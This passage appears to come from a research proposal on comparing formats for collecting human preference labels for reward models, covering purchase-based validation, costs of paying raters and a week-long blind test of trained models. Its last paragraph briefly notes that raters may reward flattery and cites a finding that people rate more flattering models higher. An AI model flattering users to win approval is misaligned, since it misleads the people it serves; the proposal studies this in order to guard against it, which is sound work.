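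Repeatable answers can still be wrong, so the main outcome should be choices collected separately from all the formats. In the second session, every rater would get real take-it-or-leave-it offers on new pairs and some old ones, each at a single random price. For each format, the researchers would fit a curve that predicts these purchases from the raters' answers, as Clithero and colleagues did for snacks. They would then compare how well the curves predict purchases by people left out of the fitting. Fitting a curve for every format keeps the price formats from scoring better merely because the offers are in cents. The researchers should also record reading times, because truthful prices from people who haven't read the responses can mislead, as *Eliciting Informed Preferences* shows.

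Paying 900 raters $15 an hour for two half-hour sessions would cost $13,500, plus at most $4,500 if each rater had $5 to spend. At 20 pairs per rater, each group would produce only 3,000 first-session labels, probably too few to detect small differences between trained models. A second stage could collect more labels in the two or three best formats, with the same number of paid hours for each format, and train a reward model on each set of labels.

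The final test should have users make the choice in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. New users would try the resulting language models on their own work for a week, without knowing which was which, and then choose one to keep. A week is better than a single session because raters may truthfully say they would pay for flattery that they later regret. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to more flattering models.
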